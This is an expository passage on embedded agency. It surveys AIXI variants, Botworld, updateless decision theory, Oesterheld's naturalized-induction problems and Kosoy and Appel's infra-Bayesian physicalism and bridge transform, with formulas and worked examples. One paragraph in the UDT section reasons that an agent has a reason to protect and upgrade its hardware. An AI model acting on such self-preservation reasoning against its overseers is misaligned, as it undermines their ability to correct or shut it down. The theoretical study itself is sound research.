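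The reader who commented on the announcement also answered this. Since an agent must ultimately decide based on its observations, the designer could define a value system *V* that assigns a reward to each history of observations and actions, and Hutter's game could use *V* in place of the built-in reward. So8res accepted that the definition works but asked where the right *V* would come from. To score diamonds, *V* would have to turn observations into a model of the world, predict the agent's behaviour and find the diamonds in the result. "That's not a value function, that's most of an AGI!" he wrote. The reader's proposal puts the bridge inside *V* but doesn't say how to build it. A tester who knows the whole universe needn't infer it from the agent's observations, but still has to find the diamonds in it.

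### Space-time embedded intelligence and Botworld

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already removed the boundary between agent and environment in 2012. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they wanted to drop AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, which include perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an inability to modify itself. In their framework, as Hibbard sets it out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the environment computes the agent and may produce a new one at every step, with a new program and new hardware. Observations need no channel of their own, because whatever the agent observes is a change in the agent. The value of a sequence of agents π₁ to πₜ is

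$$V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

where ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next agent, γ is a discount and *u* is the utility. The best agent is the first program π₁ with the highest value, among programs up to a certain length. Without the limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

This framework can express the heating-up game. Suppose the program that pauses has a 0.9 probability of becoming an agent that holds ten prizes, while the program that runs at full speed has a 0.05 probability. The pausing program then has a value of 9 prizes and the full-speed program 0.5, compared with 1 for taking a single prize. Two programs with identical outputs can have different values because ρ depends on the programs themselves.

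However, these probabilities have to come from somewhere. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ stands for the universe we live in. Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the framework gives little guidance on how to form them. *Embedded Agency* similarly objects that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Wyeth and Hutter think the most extreme version, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape, seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

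These criticisms seem fair. The agent's location, its inputs and the laws of physics are all inside ρ, and the framework doesn't help separate them. The utility is also limited because it depends only on the sequence of agents. Ten prizes count only if they leave a trace in the agent's own bits, and a forged trace would count just as much.

Botworld, a cellular automaton that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2014, specifies a particular universe. Robots move around a grid, pick up items, and build or dismantle other robots. Each robot carries a simple computer that runs a limited number of instructions per step under the grid's rules. Another robot can take that computer apart, so a robot's thinking is a process in the world that can be stopped. A player's score depends on which items end up in a chosen square, not on what a robot perceives. But the rules also specify which memory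 registers receive a robot's input and which one issues its commands, so Botworld makes embedding concrete by treating the bridge as an axiom. Botworld has no heat, so modeling Soares's box in it would require an additional rule.

### The restatement in "Embedded Agency"

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem differently. They place the question of what an agent could have done under decision theory, and naturalized induction under "embedded world-models", the study of models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Their main worry about such models concerns realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability.

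An agent can predict well without this assumption. If a Bayesian agent gives an expert an initial weight of 1/1,024, its total log loss will never exceed the expert's by more than 10 bits, even if the expert's theory is false. But this guarantee covers only forecasts. If the agent gives the truth no weight, its beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. A goal about diamonds concerns a hidden quantity, so good forecasts of camera readings wouldn't be enough to achieve it.

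A small agent might still have a hypothesis with the right laws of physics but be unable to work out what they imply. It then can't tell which percepts the laws predict, so it doesn't know how strongly a given percept supports them. A bridge hypothesis doesn't remove this difficulty, because it can translate only the world states the agent has managed to calculate.

Demski and Garrabrant describe Bensinger's proposal as an agent with three separate representations: knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" between them. They doubt that this is the right structure, since it isn't how we imagine babies learning. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who would say that each hypothesis offers a "view from nowhere", a world as if seen from outside. The remark about babies is a weak objection to an ideal that a test is supposed to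 define. Nagel's point is more serious, because a tester who marks the agent's place in a finished universe takes that outside view, and the agent has nobody to do this for it.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as joint AIXI's hypotheses do. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about the rest of its universe. Suppose the agent plays a game against a machine that may run the same software, and assigns probability 0.9 to the two making the same choice. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A player who treated the other's choice as independent of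 its own would always defect.

The prior favors such beliefs because a universe that uses the same code twice has a shorter description. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe and an environment containing a near copy of it takes 120, the two together might take only 130. The prior makes this combination roughly 2⁹⁰ times as probable as it would be if the parts were independent. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes links agents and environments in this way for any choice of programming language.

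Unlike AIXI, the agents also belong to the class of things they consider. The paper achieves this in two ways, one using the reflective oracle from earlier work at MIRI and the other using a new "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can consult. With either one, an agent that approximates the ideal can give some probability to the universe it is in, and its predictions converge to the truth along its history. This answers Soares's question about self-reference for agents with unlimited resources, but not his question about agents that must fit inside a world they can't compute.

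To compare actions, the agent works out what percepts to expect given that it takes each one. If it were certain not to take some action, this calculation would divide by zero, so the prior must give every action some probability. That avoids one of the failures described in *Embedded Agency*, but it creates the risk that the agent may believe any departure from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The agent then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out that the belief was false.

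The theory still can't handle the heating-up game. When the agent plans, it replaces its prediction of its own actions with the policy under consideration and leaves its predictions of the percepts unchanged. A policy is again a function from histories to actions, so the hot program and the cool one count as the same policy. According to an appendix on the theory's aims, the theory doesn't cover changes that the agent or its environment makes to the agent's policy. Rewards arrive as part of the percepts, and each universe describes the history from the agent's point of view, so the theory doesn't need a way to locate diamonds or the agent in a physical world.

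Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the physical side, with an environment that can run any computation and whose parts all follow the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite part of the grid, with cells for input, output and internal state. Predicting the internal cells several steps ahead requires knowing the cells in a surrounding boundary, which widens with the number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary for some number of steps coincides with the input cells, this part of the grid is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations and returns actions.

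This gives a definite answer to two of Soares's questions, what it means to embed an agent and what counts as its input, but only for worlds of this type. The table compares it with the other 2025 proposal.

| What a test needs | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Lewandowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Universes | all computable distributions over actions and percepts, and some that need an oracle | worlds with one local rule that can run any computation |
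| The agent's place | given in advance | a finite set of cells |
| Its inputs | given in advance | the cells on its boundary |
| The score | discounted rewards | "interactivity" |
| Limits on its computing | none | set by the size of its internal state |

Interactivity measures how complex an agent's future behaviour is while remaining predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning scores below the best possible, whatever its size. In a synthetic test, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. An agent can score well without winning prizes or making diamonds, so the score doesn't answer Soares's second problem. The proof also seems to exclude the heat from the agent's computing, the extra channel that Soares said was missing from Legg and Hutter's measure, unless the theorist counts the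 warm cells as outputs. The theorist also picks out the agent's cells, so the agent doesn't have to form any belief about which part of the grid it is.

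## Updateless decision theory as a way to do without bridge hypotheses

An agent can also do without a belief about where it is, if it chooses for every place where its program runs. Wei Dai described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. The idea later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. A UDT agent has goals about universes, as the diamond maximiser does, but it never uses a percept to change the probability of anything.

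### Choosing a whole map in advance

Dai starts with an algorithm *S* that receives a string of bits *X*, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Its designers give it a list of programs, any of which might be our universe, and a utility function that scores how those programs run. To decide, *S* works out what would happen in each program if *S* returned *Y* on *X*. A program that calls *S* on *X* would receive *Y* and continue running. A program might instead contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as *S*, in which case the choice of *Y* also determines what that subroutine returns.

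In Dai's first version, the agent chose an output for each input separately. The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes how this can go wrong. Somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers the agent $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, which sees the other side of the coin, chooses differently. If the agent thinks it would take $10 in the other case with probability, say, 0.7, then taking $10 has an expected value of $7 and taking $20 has an expected value of $6, so it takes $10. Dai's revised version chooses the whole map from inputs to outputs at once, so it always takes $20.

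McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map *f* as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is one way that all the universes on the list might run, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the algorithm computes *f*. Dai calls *M* a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works. The agent finds the best map before it considers any input, then looks up the input it has received in that map.

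The robot with the camera and the lamp can choose in this way. It considers four universes, because the lamp may be on or off and the camera normal or reversed. With the earlier probabilities, each universe with a normal camera has a weight of 0.45 and each with a reversed camera has a weight of 0.05.

| Map | Room if the camera is normal | Room if the camera is reversed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
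| Press the switch on a low number only | always lit | always dark | 0.9 |
| Never press | lit half the time | lit half the time | 0.5 |
| Always press | lit half the time | lit half the time | 0.5 |
| Press the switch on a high number only | always dark | always lit | 0.1 |

The robot adopts the top map. When 200 arrives, it leaves the switch alone, just as it did when it updated.

Dai gives a longer example of the same effect. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best map gives 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that ordinary updating gives.

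According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that chooses whole maps can always act like one that updates, but the reverse is not always true. The two kinds of agent act differently in counterfactual mugging, another of Dai's examples. The agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a map on which the agent pays is worth half of $10,100, or $5,050, and a map on which it refuses is worth $100. The UDT agent therefore pays. An agent that updates on heads refuses, because it considers only the $100 it would lose.

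Not everyone regards such behaviour as rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a related puzzle with two transparent boxes, in which a predictor usually leaves a million dollars only for people who will take just one box. He thinks it is rational to take both, since the agent can see that this gives it $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. This dispute is about how an agent should act on a percept it already understands, not about whether UDT removes the need for a bridge.

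### Dai's argument from Fermat's Last Theorem

Dai raised UDT in 2014 in a discussion under one of Bensinger's posts, asking whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem that somebody had already solved. He argued that mathematical facts have physical consequences. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who knows this can predict that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will find one.

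An algorithm's output on a given input is also a mathematical fact. If *S* returns "press" on 200, then every working machine that runs *S* and receives 200 will press its switch. The agent can therefore consider what would happen in all the universes it cares about if *S* returned "press", without first deciding which physical object it is.

One can be uncertain whether a particular machine runs *S*, and equally uncertain whether a particular computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Dai treated these as two cases of one general problem, which any intelligent machine must solve before it can use mathematics to predict physical events. He concluded that agents don't need a special kind of hypothesis about their own experiences.

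Another participant explained how this might prevent the accident with the anvil. The agent searches each universe for whatever depends on its output. If it drops the anvil, much of what depends on its output disappears, and the agent loses most of its means of achieving its goals. If it builds a faster machine that runs the same algorithm, more of the universe will depend on its later outputs. So the agent has a reason to protect and upgrade its hardware. This seems right, provided the agent recognises that the computer under the anvil is running its algorithm.

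### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed that UDT might supply one aspect of a bridging law, and found that exciting, but he didn't accept it as a full solution. In his equation for UDT, the agent still chose among maps from sensory sequences to actions, so a designer would have to say in advance what counts as a sensory sequence.

Dai didn't see why that was a problem. A pre-processor could encode the sensors' data in any digital format, and the agent would look up the result and send its output to the motors. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when the agent added a new sensor. The agent might build a successor with a different map, but then it would need a theory of how agents can trust their successors, which nobody had finished. Yudkowsky found it more natural to give an AI a bridge hypothesis that lets it treat any event in its memory as an observation.

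Dai could give a partial answer. If a new microphone sends its data through the old pre-processor, those data are more bits in *X*, and the map can cover every possible string of bits. This doesn't help if the microphone feeds some other part of the machine. *Embedded Agency* contains a broader version of the worry, that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

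The encoding matters even without new sensors. Suppose one machine records a lit lamp as 200 and another, otherwise identical, records it as 55. A decision about how to respond to 200 in the first machine should carry over to 55 in the second. Yudkowsky agreed that a good mathematical intuition, which nobody knew how to build, ought to detect such correspondences. This would remove some of the freedom in choosing a bridge.

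He also asked how an agent is supposed to identify computations equivalent to its own. Dai's examples avoid this difficulty because he writes the universes as short Python programs. The program for counterfactual mugging contains a line that calls *S* and passes it the word "heads". That line serves as a bridge rule because it specifies where the agent is and what it perceives. A universe made of atoms has no such line, so the agent must work out which charges in which chip amount to *S* receiving "heads".

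One of Yudkowsky's remaining complaints was about the prior, since UDT doesn't determine which universes belong on the list or how much each should count. In the 2009 post, Dai had suggested including every mathematical structure by default, since we can't rule out that all of them exist physically. He agreed in 2014 that the choice of prior was still an open problem. Another participant proposed applying Solomonoff's prior to strings that describe universes instead of strings of percepts. Their version of UDT chose among programs for an abstract robot instead of among maps. That might help with Soares's heating-up game, where two programs that compute the same map give off different amounts of heat.

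Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as solving a problem. Dai thought it was enough to reduce it to another problem that researchers would have to solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that at most one aspect of one aspect of a large problem had become part of an unsolved problem in UDT. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches us something.

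Dai's reduction seems to be progress by Bensinger's standard, because it shows that one theory of when matter carries out a computation could cover both agents and pocket calculators. But an engineer can settle what a calculator computes by choosing what its keys and display stand for. An agent looking for itself in an unfamiliar universe has nobody to make that choice, and all its goals depend on the result.

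### Why a learner keeps data and hypotheses apart

Bensinger had already considered UDT in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, where he called it the only candidate he knew of for avoiding the distinction between percepts and hypotheses without disaster. He credited the suggestion to Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Dai. He wrote that UDT gets rid of bridges by "doing away with updatable hypotheses altogether", but admitted that he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge whether this worked.

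Bensinger expected agents that do update to keep using bridge hypotheses. He argued that even if the world is all one kind of thing, an agent might still represent it best by keeping its percepts separate from its world model. This was his answer to the objection that a physical agent with a complete understanding of itself could merge the two, since both are physical and accurate beliefs should resemble the world.

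On his account, percepts and hypotheses have different functions. An agent whose model of its own mind treated them as the same kind of thing would make systematic mistakes when reasoning about its own reasoning. An agent can believe that its percepts are only events in a chip and still need to track which events revise its beliefs.

A UDT agent has no beliefs of this sort to revise, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. However, the agent still uses its input and its universes differently, since it looks up the input in a map and evaluates the map by what happens in the universes. To anyone watching the urn, the agent would also appear to be learning.

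The argument also applies again to any machine that could be built. If a camera reports numbers from 0 to 255, twenty readings can form 2¹⁶⁰ different inputs, about 10⁴⁸. No computer could work out a separate response to each one beforehand. A practical machine would need a shortcut, and the obvious one is to revise its hypotheses as the readings arrive.

### Which physical object is the agent?

*Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) describes a problem the machine faces if it does revise its hypotheses. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Both require the probability of each world model given what the agent has observed, so both need a way to tell which worlds contain the agent making that observation.

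Oesterheld imagines an agent that makes an observation and considers five equally probable worlds. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes the observation, so the agent eliminates all three and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. Eliminating a world is easy when it contains only rocks, but Oesterheld thinks that in general the agent faces Bensinger's problem of building bridges.

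He shows that a decision can depend on which agents count as instances of you. Suppose that only one of two worlds is real, and each contains an agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is one too, and the worlds are equally probable, pressing has an expected value of −24.5. If it isn't, you can infer from your existence that world 2 isn't real, so pressing gains 1 unit. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both recommend pressing in the second case but not in the first.

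Oesterheld doubts that this question always has an objective answer, because he sees no way to test whether a physical process implements an algorithm. He considers counting a process as an instance of a program if their outputs agree, but finds this inadequate as an account of experience. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, return the same sorted list by different steps. The objection has less force for UDT, because if two sorting machines always give the same output, a choice about that output has consequences through both, whatever happens inside them.

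His own solution is to add an imaginary, non-physical copy of the agent, a "logical zombie", to every world and have the agent pretend to be that copy. The agent then never has to locate itself in the world, and it affects real events only in the sense that its choice is evidence about what real agents do. This approach doesn't work with causal decision theory, because the zombie causes nothing.

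It also has an awkward result for evidential decision theory. In the problem with two possible worlds, the agent never presses the button, even if world 2 obviously contains no implementation of its algorithm, because it can't treat its own existence as evidence against that world.

Dai replied that the original UDT already handled the problem in much the same way. Oesterheld was aware that UDT avoided bridge hypotheses, but answered that, as far as he knew, it had not been fully formalized because its mathematical intuition was still unspecified.

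### Two machines running one program

Another of Oesterheld's problems puts both agents in the same world. Suppose two machines stand in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing machine 1's button creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing machine 2's destroys 50. Both machines run *S*, and both have just received 200.

A UDT agent compares two possible outputs of *S* on 200. If *S* returns "press", both machines press, for a total of −49. If it returns "don't press", neither machine presses and the total is 0, so the agent chooses "don't press". In the words of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, "You're all your copies at once", so the agent doesn't have to decide which machine it is or, as UDASSA would, weigh the two by the length of their addresses.

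A causal decision theorist that was certain it was machine 1 would press to gain the 1 unit. Machine 2 runs the same program on the same percept, so it would be equally certain that it was machine 1 and would press too.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates updatelessness from the idea of choosing the output of every instance of one's decision function. UDT succeeds here because of the second idea, which lets the agent act without working out which machine it is. Updatelessness doesn't contribute, because there is only one percept to respond to.

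Suppose that machine 1's room is lit and machine 2's is dark. With normal cameras, machine 1 receives 200 and machine 2 receives 5, so the map "press on 200 only" gains 1 unit, the best possible result. But if there is a 0.1 probability that both cameras are reversed, the same map has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1, and never pressing is better. Doubt about what 200 means still changes the choice, but it takes the form of doubt about the wiring in each universe.

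Doubt about where the program runs can matter just as much. In the earlier case where both machines receive 200, suppose machine 2 is an unfamiliar model that runs *S* with probability *q* and otherwise acts the same whether or not the agent presses. Pressing then changes the expected total by 1 − 50*q*, so the agent should press only if *q* is below 2%. An agent that puts *q* at 1% presses for an expected gain of half a unit, but loses 49 if machine 2 does run *S*.

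An agent that updates, such as the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, could learn about *q* by watching. Suppose *q* starts at 1%, and the alternative is that machine 2 chooses by tossing a coin. After the two machines agree on ten choices, *q* rises to about 91%. A UDT agent can respond to the same record only because its map already contains an entry for it.

UDT removes the need for a belief of the form "I am this object" and for a fixed rule that equates percepts with the symbols a program prints. It doesn't solve the problem of specifying the agent's goal. Dai's post lists the faithful translation of preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs as a major open problem. A diamond maximiser, for example, would still need a way to identify diamonds within those programs.

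An updateless agent asks where its algorithm *S* runs and on what input, instead of asking what its percepts mean. It can still make the same two kinds of mistake as an agent with a badly set penalty on bridge hypotheses. If its test for running *S* is too loose, a rock passes under some contrived encoding, and the agent may choose its output based on what it supposes the rock will do as a result. If the test is too strict, a robot with a replaced memory board fails it, and the agent ignores the only body it could have used. Dai left the test to the mathematical intuition, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to define which programs a universe runs.

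## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel published a test of this kind in November 2021. By their definition, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program returned a different output. A rock doesn't run the robot's program, because the rock would look the same whether the program returned "press" or "don't press". A robot with a new memory board still runs it, because the program's output determines whether the lamp goes out.

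Kosoy and Appel call their theory infra-Bayesian physicalism. They use "physicalism" to mean only that the agent has no privileged place in the world. The term doesn't commit them to the physicalism about consciousness that the 2025 post on Solomonoff induction discussed, and their agents care about computations, not about what carries them out. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy to explain the theory without most of its mathematics.

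### Beliefs judged by their worst case

Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesian beliefs for agents whose prior leaves out the true environment, the case that worried Demski and Garrabrant. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that no agent can treat every environment as possible from the start.

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy uses a stream of bits to show what goes wrong when some of the data follows a pattern that the agent has never considered. The odd bits follow such a pattern, while the even bits follow one that the agent could learn. Suppose hypothesis A gives each even bit a 3/4 probability of being 1 and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, while hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair tosses and gives each odd bit a 3/4 probability of being 1. A is right about the even bits, but every odd bit is 1. B gains about 0.58 bits of evidence over A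 from each odd bit and loses an average of only 0.19 from each even bit. After 100 pairs, the agent favours B by nearly a trillion to one, so it wrongly treats the even bits as fair tosses because it never considered the true pattern in the odd bits.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them. Its version of A contains every distribution in which the even bits are 1 three-quarters of the time, whatever the odd bits do, so the odd bits no longer count for or against A. When an agent can't assign a probability to something, economists call this Knightian uncertainty. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the approach builds on an older field called imprecise probability.

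The agent scores each action by its lowest expected value across the distributions in the set, and chooses the action with the highest score. If the robot knows only that its lamp is on with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, leaving the switch alone guarantees an expected value of 0.3, and pressing it guarantees 0.2. If the robot could also light a candle that is worth 0.4 whatever the lamp does, it would choose the candle. A Bayesian who settled on the middle of the range, 0.55, would leave the switch alone. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the infra-Bayesian's expected value is at least as high as the worst case it planned for.

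Kosoy and Appel work with losses instead of utilities, so their worst case is the highest expected loss. Their sets also include measures whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and if a set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller measure.

### A joint belief about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory is a set Θ of measures over pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a list of the outputs of all the programs the agent might consider and *x* is a state of the physical world, which may cover its whole history. The agent doesn't know most of the outputs, so it treats many lists as possible, just as a person might leave open whether a long calculation will return 0 or 1. Because the measures are over pairs, a hypothesis can describe how the physical world depends on what programs return. For example, the number on a calculator's display depends on the output of the program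 the calculator is running.

Some programs never halt, so they have no output to put in the list. Kosoy told Filan that this is not a problem, because the agent can imagine that such a program returns something and stay uncertain about what it returns, since it will never see the result.

Each hypothesis may describe physical states in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms, or quantum fields. A goal therefore can't refer directly to *x*, because a goal about tennis balls would have no meaning in a hypothesis about fields. But every hypothesis uses the same list of programs, so Kosoy and Appel state goals in terms of programs. To do that, they need a way to get from a belief about programs and physics to a belief about which programs the physical world runs.

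### The bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of the lists of outputs that the physical world doesn't distinguish from the true list *y*. If the world contains a calculator that has just displayed the output of some program, α contains only lists that agree with the display. If nothing in the world reveals the output, α can contain lists with every possible value for it. A smaller α means the world displays more facts about computation.

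A measure θ over triples (*y*, α, *x*), with *y* always in α, belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it passes a test. Take any rule *s* that rewrites lists of outputs. Apply it to every *y*, discard the cases where the new list isn't in α, and then ignore α. The result is

$$\theta'(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\,:\,y'\in\alpha}\ \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

and it must belong to Θ for every choice of *s*. In other words, one may change the outputs of programs in any way that doesn't contradict what the world displays, and the agent must still consider the outcome possible.

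The smallest interesting case has one program that returns 0 or 1 and one physical register that holds 0 or 1. The agent has no idea what the program returns.

Suppose first that the register always copies the output, so the only possible pairs are output 0 with register 0 and output 1 with register 1. To test whether the output could go undisplayed, take output 0, register 0 and α = {0, 1}. Because 1 is in α, the output may be rewritten to 1, but this gives output 1 with register 0, which the agent considers impossible, so the measure fails the test. With α = {0}, the test discards this rewriting because 1 is not in α, and the measure passes. The register therefore displays the output, and the program is certainly running.

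Now suppose a coin toss sets the register, regardless of what the program returns. With α = {0, 1}, rewriting the output from 0 to 1 gives a fair coin toss paired with output 1, which the agent also considered possible. The measure therefore passes, and the program may not be running. But α = {0} also passes, for the same reason as before, so the program may be running.

Registers that copy unreliably fall in between. Write φ(0) and φ(1) for the register's probabilities under each output, and *d* for the largest difference between the probabilities that φ(0) and φ(1) give to any event. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program is not running is

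$$1-d\big(\varphi(0),\varphi(1)\big)$$

| Register | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | always 0 | always 1 | 1 |
| Copies it nine times in ten | 0 with probability 0.9 | 1 with probability 0.9 | at least 0.8 |
| Ignores it | a fair coin | a fair coin | anything from 0 to 1 |

We can interpret the 0.8 in the middle row as the register copying the output 80% of the time and tossing a coin the other 20%. The coin matches the output half the time, so the register and the output agree 90% of the time overall.

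The table gives only lower limits, so the agent can become certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel chose this because a finer description of the world may reveal a computation that a coarser one left out. For example, a description of a laptop in terms of its keys and screen leaves out whatever its processor is doing in the background.

### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

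If we replace the agent's ignorance about the output with an ordinary belief that 0 and 1 are equally likely, and keep the register that ignores the program, each of the four pairs of output and register value has probability 1/4. Θ then contains only this distribution and the measures smaller than it.

Suppose some of the probability for output 0 and register 0 comes with α = {0, 1}. A rule that turns every 0 into a 1 moves this probability to the pair with output 1 and register 0. That pair already has 1/4, so its total now exceeds 1/4 and the measure fails. Any measure that passes and still sums to 1 must have α = {0} or α = {1} throughout. The program then counts as running even though nothing in the world depends on it.

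The same thing happens when the agent is certain of an output. If it knows that 2 + 2 is 4, changing the answer to 5 always gives something it considers impossible, so every universe counts as running the sum. The definition is useful only for programs whose outputs the agent has Knightian uncertainty about. The agent needs the same uncertainty about its own future actions, since otherwise it couldn't meaningfully consider actions it won't take.

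This makes it hard to say whether running a program is an objective matter. If Θ expresses what one agent knows, two agents who know different amounts of arithmetic will disagree about which programs the same universe runs. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem and offer a partial answer. An agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the world now displays that fact, and anyone who knows what the agent has learned should agree. Kosoy and Appel want a formal theory of this, which might also answer Oesterheld's doubts.

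### How the robot finds itself

The robot knows its own program *G*, which takes the robot's history of percepts and actions and returns the next action. To find out what it would perceive under a hypothesis, the robot works out which histories the universe would run *G* on.

Under a hypothesis in which the lamp is lit and the camera is normal, the lamp goes out if *G* returns "press" on 200 and stays lit if *G* returns "don't press". The world depends on *G*'s output for 200, so it runs *G* on 200. It doesn't depend on *G*'s output for 5, because the camera never delivers a 5. The robot therefore expects to receive 200 under this hypothesis, and 5 under a hypothesis with an unlit lamp. When 200 arrives, the robot can use the number as evidence, although nobody has told it which charges in its memory chip stand for 200.

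Filan asked how much work it takes to specify which physical events depend on which programs. Kosoy replied that the prior should include every kind of dependence, and that evidence will narrow them down. The bridge therefore remains, but it is now a fact about the world, namely that certain motors do what *G* returns on certain inputs. Kosoy and Appel claim that this fact adds nothing to a hypothesis's description length. That is plausible where a correct theory of chips already implies that this particular chip computes *G*. They hadn't yet defined a simplicity prior for such hypotheses, so nobody could check how many bits the change saves.

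A universe that doesn't run *G* has no influence on the agent's choices, because nothing the agent does makes a difference there. A theory that explains how the robot came to exist, such as a history of the factory that built it, therefore has more influence than one that makes robots unlikely. A Cartesian agent can't reason this way, since it takes its own existence for granted.

The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking when one computer becomes two. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but a single machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, or one with thicker wires, is harder to classify. On her account, a universe either runs *G* on a given history or it doesn't. This removes UDASSA's puzzle about the computer two atoms thick. It also means the agent gives no extra weight to a world where a million machines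 have received 200, which some people will find hard to accept.

### Choosing a policy and trusting one's memory

The agent chooses a whole policy in advance, as an updateless agent does. For each policy π it keeps only those measures in the bridge transform in which *G* behaves as π prescribes, and takes the worst:

$$\text{loss}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{y,\,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

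where *L* is the agent's loss function. It then follows the policy with the lowest loss.

Unlike Dai's agent, this one doesn't take responsibility for every run of its program. Somebody might run *G* on a made-up history, giving it memories of events that never happened. An agent that had to plan for all such cases could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require *G* to follow π only on histories that the universe has run from the beginning, with *G* having really returned each earlier action. Similarly, if the computer the agent uses for calculations has returned a false result, the agent isn't responsible for what *G* does next.

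The definitions also give a score for any program *G*, which is the kind of measure Soares wanted. The score is the negative logarithm of the fraction of policies, drawn at random from some baseline, that do at least as well as *G*. If only one policy in 1,024 does at least as well, *G* scores 10 bits.

Soares's heating-up game still seems to be a problem. The program that reverses the hash at full speed and the one that pauses to cool down return the same output. A world that depends on the output of one also depends on the output of the other, so an agent that knows they are equivalent can't treat them as separate computations. Kosoy later chose a definition of learning that leaves out most side effects of the agent's own thinking, because an agent that had to worry about them couldn't experiment freely.

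### Goals about computations

The loss function *L* depends only on the outputs of programs and on which of them the universe runs. A selfish agent, one that cares only about its own percepts, can use this to value being run on certain inputs. In Kosoy's example to Filan, it wants the universe to run its program on an input that says it is having a nice bath and some tasty food. For an agent like this, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

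$$L(y,\alpha)=\min_{h}\ \max_{d}\ \ell(d)$$

Here *h* is a history along which the universe runs *G*, *d* is a full-length life that begins with *h*, and ℓ(*d*) is the loss of that life. If a copy of the agent stops early, the formula uses the worst possible continuation of its life. If several copies exist, only the best-off one counts.

Suppose one copy of the agent has a complete life with a loss of 0.4. Another copy has a delightful morning and then stops. Lives that begin with such a morning have losses from 0.1 to 1, and the second copy is assigned the highest of these, 1. The agent's loss is the lower of the two copies' losses, 0.4.

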